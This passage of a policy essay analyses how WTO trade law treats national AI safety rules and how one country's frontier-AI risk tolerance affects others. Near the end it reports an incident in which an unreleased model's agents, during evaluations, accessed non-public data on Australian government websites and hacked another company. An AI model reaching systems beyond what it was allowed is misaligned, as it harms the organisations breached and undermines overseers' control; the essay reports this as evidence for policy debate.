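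If the AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot, the main rules are in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, which governs product regulations that are not SPS measures. Its preamble recognises that a country may take measures necessary to protect life, health or the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate", which is close to the SPS wording. Under Article 2.2, however, a regulation must have a legitimate objective and may restrict trade only as much as that objective requires, which depends partly on how much harm would follow if the objective were not met. The article lists human health, safety and national security as legitimate objectives, and others can qualify.

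The TBT Agreement sets weaker scientific requirements than the SPS Agreement. It does not require a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 lists scientific information as only one of the things to consider when assessing a risk. Its duty to recognise foreign rules is also weaker, since a country need only give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's regulations as equivalent.

Where an international standard exists, members must use it as a basis for their regulations unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their objective. Many AI standards could qualify. By August 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC had together published 31 and were working on 36 more, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024). But *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that the ISO's work on trustworthy AI did not specify how trustworthy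 a system has to be, and that social and political choice is decisive on that question. These standards might therefore not constrain a cautious government much, since a country can hardly depart from an international level of AI safety if no standard sets one.

If people use the AI online, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably applies instead. Under GATS, members open their markets only in the sectors listed in their schedules of commitments. A member that breaks a commitment can rely on Article XIV, whose general exceptions include those for measures necessary to protect life or health, public morals or public order. GATT, which governs trade in goods, has similar exceptions for health and public morals in Article XX.

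Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, the country challenging a measure has to prove that it is more restrictive than necessary. Under the general exceptions, the country defending the measure has to prove that it is necessary, though the complaining country must name any alternative it thinks would work. A cautious government is therefore better off if its measure falls under the TBT Agreement than if it needs an exception.

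### Asbestos and old tyres

The SPS Agreement states the right to choose a level of protection, and tribunals have also recognised it under the general exceptions. In 1996 France banned asbestos and products containing it, and Canada, which exported asbestos, complained to the WTO. In its 2001 ruling, EC–Asbestos, the Appellate Body called it "undisputed" that members may decide what level of health protection is appropriate in a given situation. France had chosen a level that would halt the spread of asbestos-related disease.

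Canada's proposed alternative was "controlled use", in which people would work with asbestos cement under safety rules. The panel had found that this might leave a significant risk even where people followed the rules carefully, and that its effectiveness was particularly doubtful for builders and do-it-yourself enthusiasts. The Appellate Body let the ban stand, saying that nobody could reasonably expect France to adopt an alternative that continued the very risk it wanted to halt. As under the SPS Agreement, France did not have to put a number on the risk and could rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists.

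A defender of strict AI rules could make good use of this ruling, but its value is limited for two reasons. The right was "undisputed", so the Appellate Body did not have to argue for it. The evidence of danger was also overwhelming. All four of the panel's experts agreed that asbestos cement was dangerous, and international bodies had recognised asbestos as a cause of cancer since 1977.

Brazil's evidence was less direct in Brazil–Retreaded Tyres, which the Appellate Body decided in 2007. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones. Heaps of waste tyres catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes breed, and Brazil wanted to reduce these risks "to the maximum extent possible". The Appellate Body confirmed that an alternative must preserve a country's right to achieve its desired level of protection. Landfills, stockpiles and incinerators did not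 do this because they carried risks of their own.

However, the Appellate Body held that even an import ban with an ambitious aim must make a "material contribution" to that aim, not just a marginal one, because such bans are so restrictive. Brazil did not have to quantify the contribution. It could rely on predictions, or on qualitative reasoning based on hypotheses that had been tested and were supported by sufficient evidence. The Appellate Body observed that some preventive measures, such as those against climate change, show results only with time. That would help a government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, since it could not point to past ones.

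Brazil still lost, because it had exempted tyres imported from its partners in a South American trade bloc and its courts had let in used tyres for Brazilian companies to retread. The Appellate Body considered these exceptions arbitrary discrimination. As in the salmon dispute, it objected to the government's exceptions and not to its level of protection.

Neither ruling decided how far the TBT Agreement protects a chosen level of risk. In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the Appellate Body said panels applying Article 2.2 should look at how much a regulation actually contributes to its objective. A proposed alternative then only has to match what the regulation achieves, not what the government hoped it would achieve. This gives a stated aim less weight than it has under the SPS Agreement.

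### A barred model, step by step

Suppose a company releases a new frontier model that runs on servers in its home country and that people use through a website. Another country bars the model but still allows older ones, because it fears the new model would help people make biological weapons. Its published policy is that no new model may make such help easier to get than it already is. The company's home government complains to the WTO.

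*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, describes AI's effect on both goods and services, which suggests that AI can be either. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine) would treat AI built into a robot as part of a good, and AI that supplies information and ideas directly as a service. On that view, GATS applies to the website.

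The classification would be harder if the company sold a copy of the model for customers to run on their own computers. A customer could download the file or receive it on a disk. Sekine compares such products with music, which people can buy on a CD or online, and finds no clear answer. The EU has sided with the countries that would apply GATS, even though its AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products.

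A country has to open its market to a foreign AI service only if it made a relevant commitment in its GATS schedule. Members wrote most of these schedules in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to frontier models, so a panel would probably consider whether commitments on computer services such as data processing extend to AI. Even without a relevant commitment, the country cannot favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's.

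If it made a full commitment, the ban is probably a breach. Article XVI prohibits unlisted limits on the number of service suppliers. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that an American ban on online gambling was such a limit, because it set the number at zero. The rest of the example assumes a full commitment, so the country needs an exception.

**Does the exception cover the country's aim?** Protecting people from biological weapons is plainly a matter of life and health. Protecting voters from manipulation by AI might fit under public order or public morals, and Sekine notes that panels have respected the importing country's values when interpreting Article XIV. The government might also invoke the separate essential security exception, though Sekine thinks it would be hard to use in peacetime.

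The parties would probably disagree most about whether there is a less restrictive alternative. The company's home government proposes staged access. For the first six months, only hospitals, universities and companies that have proved their identity could use the model. A filter would block dangerous questions, and the developer would report attempts to get around it. The developer would open the model to the public only if this period went well.

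In this hypothetical example, the country's testers ask each system 1,000 questions about biological weapons. The older models give useful answers to 10, and the new model gives useful answers to 200 without the filter and 8 with it. None of those 8 answers is more dangerous than what the older models provide. On this evidence, staged access satisfies the country's policy, so the country could not justify the ban as necessary. If the filtered model had given useful answers to 60, staged access would not have satisfied the policy, and the ban would be much easier to defend.

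A careful government would also ask who the users are. As with asbestos, a control that works for trained professionals may not work for amateurs. The filter might work in hospitals but fail once thousands of people compete to break it. The government would then have a good argument for keeping the model from the public, but a poor one for keeping it from hospitals.

The government could try to defend its ban by adopting a stricter policy under which a new model may give no useful answers at all. The filtered model gives 8, so it would no longer be an adequate alternative to the ban. But the country already tolerates 10 useful answers from older models, and if a domestic company makes those models, the ban looks like protection for that company. The general exceptions do not cover arbitrary discrimination.

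The alternative must also be one that the country can carry out. In the tyres dispute, the Appellate Body accepted that an alternative is not reasonably available if it would impose prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. A small country without experts who can test a model could argue that testing is not reasonably available to it, although this argument would be weaker if the developer paid for independent tests.

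If the same model controlled an imported robot, the TBT Agreement might apply. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body said that a ban on asbestos fibres alone might not be a technical regulation, because it would not prescribe any product characteristics. The French decree was a technical regulation because it also required other products to be free of asbestos. By the same reasoning, the TBT Agreement might not cover a ban on a single model, but it would cover a rule that no robot may contain a model without certain safeguards.

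AI products also change after they are sold. When a manufacturer modifies an approved product, the TBT Agreement limits new checks to what is needed to decide whether the product still meets the rules. That makes sense for a toaster with a new plug, but retraining a model may change its behaviour unexpectedly, so a government could reasonably argue that it needs to repeat most of the tests.

### What evidence a government would need

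EC–Hormones would not bind a panel in an AI case, because neither the TBT Agreement nor the general exceptions require the kind of risk assessment the EC lacked. It is still a good guide to what evidence would persuade a panel. The EC had studies showing that hormones can cause cancer, but none showing that the residues in meat were dangerous.

Most public arguments about catastrophic AI are as general as the cancer studies in the hormones dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would be useful background for a panel, but it does not show that a particular model, with its developer's safeguards, gives dangerous help to people in a particular country. A well-known scientist's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence because, like Dr Lucier's estimate in the hormones dispute, it would not come from a study of the product itself.

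Tests of the specific model come closest to the assessment that the EC lacked. Developers publish some of their own results in "system cards", which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test frontier models. If panels followed the SPS rulings that let a government rely on another country's assessment, the importing country would not have to repeat these tests.

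But a test of a model's abilities would not be enough by itself. The government would also need to show three other things:

- that the danger remains in the version it is barring, since the developer may have added safeguards after the test;
- that the model gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere;
- that somebody might realistically use it to cause harm, given the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

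The country would also have to explain how a ban would reduce the danger. This is difficult because a foreign model can cause harm even in a country that has banned it.

The evidence might be hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, some AI companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. An exporting country would say that this is only theoretical uncertainty, which does not count as a risk under the SPS rulings. The importing country would reply that the companies had tested these models and were worried enough to add safeguards.

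The importing country's reply seems stronger if the tests produced alarming results that nobody could confirm without a dangerous experiment. If the companies had not tested enough, the exporting country has a point. Either way, the added safeguards complicate the case for a ban, because the importing country would need evidence about the model as its users would receive it, with the safeguards in place.

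Testing may be less reliable for AI than for meat. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* describes two long-standing problems. An expert system, an older kind of AI, needs human experts to check it, and it is unclear who can check one that outperforms them. A system that draws inferences from new information can also behave in ways that no earlier test covered. If a panel expected the same precision as in a study of hormone residues, AI testers might be unable to provide it.

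### Should the cautious country have to prove the danger?

There is a good reason to make the importing country prove its case. Otherwise, a government could protect a domestic AI company by naming any disaster that a foreign rival's model might cause, because the rival could never prove that its model was perfectly safe.

Yet for frontier AI this would put the burden on the side that knows less. The developer has the model, the test results and the people who understand them, just as the exporters had the best data on the hormone MGA. Wrongly admitting a dangerous model may also do harm that is impossible to undo, whereas wrongly barring a safe one deprives a country's people of its benefits only until the government corrects the error.

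For some products, national law already makes the producer show that they are safe. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, requires approval before sale for higher-risk medical devices, and examines the scientific evidence more closely for these than for simpler devices, as *Trading Artificial Intelligence* explains. Trade law permits systems like this. Article 5 of the TBT Agreement allows a country to demand positive assurance that a product meets its rules before it goes on sale, provided that:

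- the procedure is no stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence, considering the risks if the product does not comply;
- foreign producers get treatment no less favourable than domestic ones;
- the authorities protect confidential information.

A government could therefore require every developer, foreign or domestic, to submit its model for biological-weapons tests. It would have to justify the requirement to other countries, but it would not have to prove that each model was dangerous. A developer that refused to share its results would not get approval. Article 5 applies only to products, but GATS allows licensing and technical standards for services, within its own limits.

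This divides the burden more fairly than making either side prove everything, and it is also more practical for a cautious government. A ban on one model needs strong evidence about that model, which the government may be unable to get, while a testing requirement needs only good evidence that models of this kind can be dangerous. The safety report would be much more useful for justifying a testing requirement than a ban. The requirement could still fail if the tests were arbitrary or if only domestic models could reach the pass mark.

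### The EU AI Act and the TBT Committee

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent example of a government choosing how much AI risk to accept. It bans some uses, such as inferring workers' emotions for purposes other than health or safety. It classifies others as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight and a risk management system. Since August 2025, separate rules for general-purpose models have required developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". Developers that meet the requirements can sell in the EU, so for frontier models the Act resembles batch testing more than a ban.

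The EU AI Act does not state a level of protection, whereas Australia stated one for apples. Sekine observes that the Act requires companies to build a risk management system but sets no threshold they must reach. Article 9, on high-risk systems, says that the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no scale. If another country challenged the Act, a panel would have to work out the EU's level from the requirements themselves. The EU would then have less control over what counts as an adequate alternative.

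Sekine thinks the Act could be consistent with WTO law, although he considers the necessity requirement the biggest hurdle. He also thinks exceptions written in 1994 are a poor way to assess AI rules, and would prefer countries to negotiate new ones. No WTO tribunal had ruled on the Act by late 2026.

So far governments have mostly argued about digital rules in committees. In the TBT Committee, a member can raise a "specific trade concern" about another member's regulation, often while it is still a draft. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, counted 47 concerns about digital products up to the summer of 2025, 25 of them raised since 2020. Of the 47, 19 were against China and 16 were against the EU. China raised 14 of the 16 against the EU.

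One of these was about the AI Act. China made eight points about the proposal, including that its definition of AI was too broad. The EU answered that its definition overlapped with one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. China later dropped the point, and the final definition remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its law to others and took little advice from them.

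The EU apparently did not argue that the TBT Agreement does not apply to AI. Other members had raised similar objections to earlier digital rules. Korea once argued that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under GATS. The TBT Committee has also held sessions on AI, including one in November 2025 on standards for emerging technologies. At a 2023 session, members discussed how hard it is to regulate digital products whose properties change over time, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. This practice suggests that governments are willing to treat at least some AI rules as product regulations, but it does not settle the law.

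The committee cannot make a country change its rules. By November 2025, members had raised concerns about China's cybersecurity and encryption laws 26 and 27 times respectively, but China had shown little sign of changing them. This is somewhat reassuring for a government that wants strict AI rules, since it can keep them despite objections raised there.

### Pressure outside the WTO

A powerful trading partner can put far more pressure on a cautious government than the TBT Committee can. The EU and the United States promised in their joint statement of August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A few days later, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. Neither mentioned the AI Act, but a government planning strict rules for American models would have noticed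 both.

Pressure of this kind bypasses the safeguards that the EC had in the hormones dispute. The United States had to win its case before it could retaliate lawfully, and arbitrators then capped the amount. A government that threatens tariffs unilaterally does not have to identify a less restrictive alternative or show that the other country's evidence is weak. The threatened country could bring its own WTO complaint, but the United States could prevent a final ruling by appealing.

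A country can also agree to narrow its own choice by signing a trade agreement, though most clauses on AI in these agreements are mild. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that only five agreements had such clauses by 2024, and that most of the five encourage cooperation on safe and ethical AI. For example, the agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore commits them to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trustworthy AI and to consider international principles.

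Clauses on software could matter more. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to demand a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. Regulators may still demand it for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could therefore examine the source code of a suspicious American system, but it is less clear whether Mexico could require every developer to hand over code before release. It is also unclear whether the clause covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A country that wants to test frontier models before admitting them would be wise to settle these questions before signing such a clause.

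## A country that accepts more AI risk than others

An import ban restricts people who want to sell or use an AI model in the country that imposes the ban, but not the company that trains the model abroad or the government that permits the training. That government may think faster medical research or a lead over a rival justifies a chance of catastrophe that its neighbours would refuse. Several governments argued in 2025 and 2026 that each country should make such decisions for itself, and their reasons deserve serious consideration.

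### The sovereignty case

The United States has made the case most bluntly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that his government totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI (Axios, 2025). In another UN statement that year, the United States said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

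In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to focus on the needs of particular people. He warned that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. As a historical warning, he cited nuclear power, which in his view could have been a foundation for abundance but went unused for decades.

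President Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf, and added, "You should do the same for your people," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He was therefore describing a right that every country has.

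China disagrees with the United States about much of AI policy but makes a similar claim. In July 2026 it submitted *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) to a UN meeting on digital security. According to the ministry's summary, every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a state-media account, adds that countries may also choose which AI products they use and that nobody should force them to take sides.

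Countries with weaker AI industries have other worries. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the same week in September. India's foreign minister defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister warned that slowing down must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", with a few countries or companies controlling access to the technology. Russia's mission to the UN similarly saw a high risk that Western states in the Security Council would impose a self-serving approach to AI on everyone else, according to РАПСИ's Russian-language report *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026).

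The strongest argument for letting a country accept more AI risk than others is that a single international limit would be dangerous. To enforce it, an international body would have to inspect laboratories and stop projects. Whoever controlled that body would have great power over a valuable technology, and the countries with the most influence over it would probably be those that already lead in AI. If the body set the limit too low and delayed a cancer drug by five years, patients in every country would wait. There is no agreed estimate of the danger, so the limit would rest on one group's guess. National governments make mistakes too, but voters can remove some of them, and other countries can watch the results and choose differently.

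The WTO precedent gives this case some support, since governments that badly wanted open markets still left the level of protection to each member. However, most of these speakers were rejecting a central regulator, and a government can do that while accepting a duty not to endanger other countries. Some of the same governments have come close to this position:

- China's paper calls for a global standard for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose, as Tao and Sun report. China is also not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).
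- An Indian diplomat said that AI standards should consider "interdependence across borders" (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).
- A senior American official saw potential benefits in working with other countries on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

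By contrast, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that because AI will affect every state, every state must have had the opportunity to shape the rules.

### Harms that stay mostly at home

Kratsios's claim that governance must be local is persuasive for harms that stay mostly within one jurisdiction. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets help with the rent, and the system wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. The rejected applicants live in the city and can appeal, go to court or vote for a mayor who will scrap the system. Similarly, if a company's hiring software marks down older applicants, most of the people who miss out on jobs are in a labour market that their own government regulates.

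Countries may also have good reasons to regulate the same AI system differently. Suppose a diagnostic system misses 5 per cent of tuberculosis cases. A country with plenty of radiologists might reject it because they miss fewer cases, while a country where most patients never see a radiologist might welcome it. If an international body banned the system there to protect patients, it would be overriding their wishes.

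A foreign government can block imports of the diagnostic system or the hiring software, or require tests first. These products can do harm abroad, but mainly in countries that let them in, so they remain closely comparable to food.

The comparison fails for an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on foreign hospitals or a system that escapes human control, because the harm can reach a country that never admitted the product. One general-purpose model can create both domestic and international risks, since it might sort job applications and also help somebody design a pathogen, so classifying whole systems as one or the other makes little sense. A government could keep full control over how its employers use a model while other countries still have a claim to be protected from a pathogen designed with its help.

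### Testing the four reasons

The four plausible reasons for letting each country choose its own level of food safety also support national choice about the rent system. They give much weaker support to national choice about a risk whose victims live in other countries.

**Different values.** Suppose the people of one country would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe for the benefits of advanced AI, and people in a neighbouring country would accept only 1 in 100,000. If they disagreed about the risk from raw-milk cheese, each country could have the level of risk it wanted. But if the first country's choice on AI exposes both to the same catastrophe, only one country can have the level it wants. The neighbours' values matter as much as anyone's, so the difference in values is here a reason against letting one country decide for both. The neighbours also haven't taken the risk voluntarily,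 and the SPS Agreement itself distinguishes risks that people take voluntarily from those they don't.

**Accountability.** This reason fails most clearly. Kratsios's advice that other governments legislate for their own people works only if their laws can protect those people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments must help shape them, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Government involvement would be an improvement, but the US government is accountable to Americans, and people in other countries have no more say over it than over OpenAI's board.

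Countries differ in their circumstances and in what they gain from taking a risk. This is a reason to let each set its own acceptable level, and it partly applies to frontier AI. Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future to paranoia, and he listed health care, education and agriculture among the areas that AI could transform. A poor country may gain more from AI than a rich one does, and a common limit that ignored this would be unfair. But a large benefit to one country does not reduce the risk to another. Most of the benefits he described also come from using AI, and a country can use AI in its clinics without training a frontier model itself, although someone has to have trained one first.

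A government that underestimates a food risk mostly harms its own people, but when an AI release could cause a catastrophe shared by all countries, the most optimistic government decides for everyone. Suppose ten governments each consider whether to permit a release that is in fact too dangerous. The evidence is poor, so each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

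Separate decisions do protect against the opposite mistake, which is forbidding a safe release everywhere. If each of the ten governments had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding it, all ten would almost never do so, whereas a single regulator with the same error rate would forbid it everywhere one time in ten. National choice therefore guards well against too much caution but badly against too little. This trade-off is good when people can recover from a mistake, but bad if a single mistaken release could cause a permanent catastrophe.

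### How much risk a state would choose

Even a careful, well-informed government would tend to accept too much of a risk that it shares with other countries. A short calculation shows why.

Suppose a state accepts a probability *p* of global catastrophe when it permits its companies to develop frontier AI. If the catastrophe would do harm *H* worldwide, the expected harm is *pH*. Accepting more risk also brings more benefit, because companies can release stronger models sooner. But each additional unit of risk brings less benefit than the last, since a sensible government permits the most valuable projects first. A simple formula for the benefit is *b*√*p*, where *b* measures how valuable AI is, so four times the risk brings twice the benefit.

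The state receives a share *g* of the benefit and bears a share *s* of the harm. Its own net gain is

*gb*√*p* − *spH*.

The state does best by accepting more risk until the extra benefit to itself no longer exceeds the extra harm to itself. This happens when

*gb* / (2√*p*) = *sH*, which gives *p* = (*gb* / 2*sH*)².

When *g* and *s* are both set to 1, so that all of the benefit and all of the harm count, the best level for all countries together is (*b* / 2*H*)². The state therefore chooses (*g*/*s*)² times that level.

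A state that gets all the benefit and bears a quarter of the harm (*g* = 1 and *s* = 0.25) accepts 16 times too much risk. The table uses invented values of *b* = 10 and *H* = 100, in trillions of dollars.

| | Best level for all (0.25%) | Level the state chooses (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, all to the state | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Expected harm to the state | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Expected harm to other countries | 0.19 | 3.00 |
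| Net result for the state | +0.44 | +1.00 |
| Net result for other countries | −0.19 | −3.00 |
| Net result for all | +0.25 | −2.00 |

The state more than doubles its own net gain by moving from 0.25 to 4 per cent, but it turns a gain for the world into a loss. It has made no mistake about the science and has looked after its own people. Other countries lose a little even at the level that is best for the world as a whole, because they get none of the benefit in this example. They could reasonably ask for compensation.

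The state's choice departs from the level of risk that is best for all because its share of the benefit differs from its share of the harm. If both shares are a quarter, *g* equals *s* and the state chooses the best level. If it receives a quarter of the benefit but bears half of the harm, it accepts too little risk.

The multiple of 16 depends on the assumed benefit curve as well as on the shares, and is not an estimate for any real country. With a cube root in place of the square root, the same state would accept 8 times as much risk as is best for all. If the benefit grew with *p* to the power of three quarters, and so levelled off more slowly, the multiple would be 256. But for any smooth curve of this general shape, a state that gets a larger share of the benefit than of the harm will accept more risk than is best for all. The calculation also assumes that the government counts every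 gain and loss to its own people and none to foreigners. Some governments do care about foreigners, and some give too much weight to a powerful industry or the next election.

### Several developers at once

The problem gets worse when several states accept such a risk. Suppose five states develop frontier AI, and each accepts an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, and everyone in the world faces that risk. A sixth country that had decided to accept no more than 0.1 per cent would face about 49 times that much, even if it developed no AI and banned all imports.

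If all five states relied on the same flawed safety method, their failures might coincide, and the total risk could be closer to 1 per cent. That would still be ten times the risk the sixth country accepts.

Under the SPS Agreement, one country can choose strict protection and another lax protection, and both can get roughly what they chose. They cannot when the risk is of a catastrophe that would affect them both. If the lax countries have a right to accept a 1 per cent risk, the strict country has no effective right to keep its own risk to 0.1 per cent. Giving every country the same freedom to choose does not resolve this conflict, because that freedom is worth much less to a country whose choice has no effect.

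### From beef to an Australian health portal

Hormone-treated beef did not create this conflict. American shoppers ate beef from American farms, so they got much of the benefit and bore whatever risk there was. European shoppers would have borne the risk only if the beef reached their shops, and inspectors could stop most of it at the port.

An incident in Australia shows how an AI system can affect a country that has not imported it. It involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as searching websites with little human supervision. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, during an evaluation on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing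 its training incidents after its agents had hacked the American technology company Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September. That day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

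Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company's response was "not good enough" and that it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records or sensitive data. However, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

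Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays and worries within the Australian government as it handled the breach.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors its models in real time during tests. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents. Anthropic, a rival developer, said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

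An Australian import ban would not have prevented the Medicare breach. OpenAI had not released the model, so Australia had no product to test or refuse, as it would with a crate of contaminated figs. The Australian government also took no part in deciding how safely to run the evaluation, and it could not respond until OpenAI told it what had happened.

The breach is evidence that an AI system can cross a border this way, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI says the files were statistics, and nobody has reported an injury. Human hackers have attacked foreign computers for decades, and governments can reduce the danger by securing their systems, as Kwon urged Australian organisations to do. The breach does show that a foreign AI system can pose some risk to people who don't buy or use it, which foreign beef rarely does.

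### Does every activity spill over?

A defender of national choice could reply that almost everything one country does affects others. A government that subsidises its farmers lowers the income of farmers abroad, and one that keeps its schools open during a flu outbreak may let the flu spread to neighbouring countries. If every such effect gave other countries a say, a government could decide almost nothing on its own.

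This is a good reason to confine the argument to a small class of harms. Two conditions seem sensible. The possible harm should be serious, as the customary duty to prevent significant harm abroad requires. The countries at risk should also be unable to protect themselves at a reasonable cost. A biased hiring tool usually fails the second condition, because a foreign government can regulate its own employers. The Medicare breach probably fails the first, at least on OpenAI's account of it. An engineered epidemic would meet both. Some cases remain hard, such as an AI system that spreads false rumours before a foreign election, but under these conditions each country could still decide most of its own AI policy.

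### Developer states would suffer too

Another reply is that no government wants a catastrophe that would kill its own citizens, and American and Chinese cities would be as vulnerable to an engineered pathogen as any others. This is true, and it probably explains why both governments pay some attention to AI risk even though they oppose foreign control. Kratsios told the Security Council that the US government had worked with frontier developers on testing new models.

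The calculation above allows for this through *s*, the state's share of the harm. A state that gets all the benefit accepts 4 times too much risk if it bears half of the harm, and 16 times too much if it bears a quarter. A state's own exposure makes it more careful, but does not make it count foreign deaths.

Rivalry weakens the restraint further. In the example with five developers, a state that stopped entirely would reduce everyone's risk from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent, but it would give up all its benefits from development and still face most of the risk. Even if each state would prefer that all five stop, it has little reason to stop alone.

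A government is also cautious only about dangers it believes in. MeriTalk reports that Trump, in his General Assembly speech, criticised claims that AI could "kill us all". He may be right, but if he is wrong, American vulnerability to the danger will not have made American policy cautious.

### Benefits cross borders as well

The strongest reply to the calculation is that people in other countries also benefit from one country's AI. This reduces *g*, and a state that gives away most of the benefit has less reason to take excessive risks. If one country's AI companies develop a new antibiotic, for example, patients everywhere may benefit. Kratsios said in New Delhi that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States.

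Suppose the benefits followed the users, so that the United States received about a quarter of them. How close it would come to choosing the best level of risk for all countries depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were purely economic and hit every country in proportion to its income, the United States' share of the harm, *s*, would also be about a quarter, because it has roughly a quarter of the world economy. It would then choose the best level for all. If the catastrophe killed people everywhere at the same rate, and each life counted equally, *s* would be 0.04, because the country has only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and it would accept about 39 times too much risk.

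Counting users probably understates the American share of the benefits, because profits, tax revenue and any military advantage go largely to the home country. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins in AI will be "the group that wins". That kind of benefit comes at other countries' expense, so it would encourage the winner to take risks without making the world as a whole better off.

The home government can also withdraw the benefits from foreigners who rely on its companies' models, and they have no vote on that decision either. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, report that on 12 June 2026 the US administration moved to block people living outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds, and that the company suspended access worldwide.

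Still, some governments may want the developers to keep going. Nigeria and Argentina did not ask the United States to accept less risk. But that same week Finland and Norway launched a call for controls on frontier models, which 22 leaders supported. The countries at risk disagree, so a developer state cannot assume that they consent. The benefits might justify the risk to these countries, but only if someone other than the developer's government helps judge whether they do.

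### The probability is in dispute

Some people think an AI catastrophe is too unlikely for governments to plan around. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no country could contain them alone. The evidence does not yet show which view is right.

The dispute affects how much anyone should worry, but what is good for one state still differs from what is good for all. In the calculation, the ratio of the state's choice to the best level for all does not depend on *H* or *b*. If *H* is half as large as in the table, the best level for all rises from 0.25 to 1 per cent and the state's choice rises from 4 to 16 per cent, which is still 16 times as high. The difference disappears only if frontier AI creates no risk of this kind.

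Sceptics can fairly ask for evidence before they give up national control. WTO tribunals required the European Communities to produce a risk assessment before keeping beef out, and it would be odd if the mere possibility of a catastrophe justified much broader restrictions. But the permissive country should also have to produce evidence. If nobody knows whether a release is dangerous, the developer's government does not know that it is safe. That government also has a strong interest in the answer, so its assessment should not be final for the people abroad whom it exposes to the risk.

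### Does international law already require regulation?

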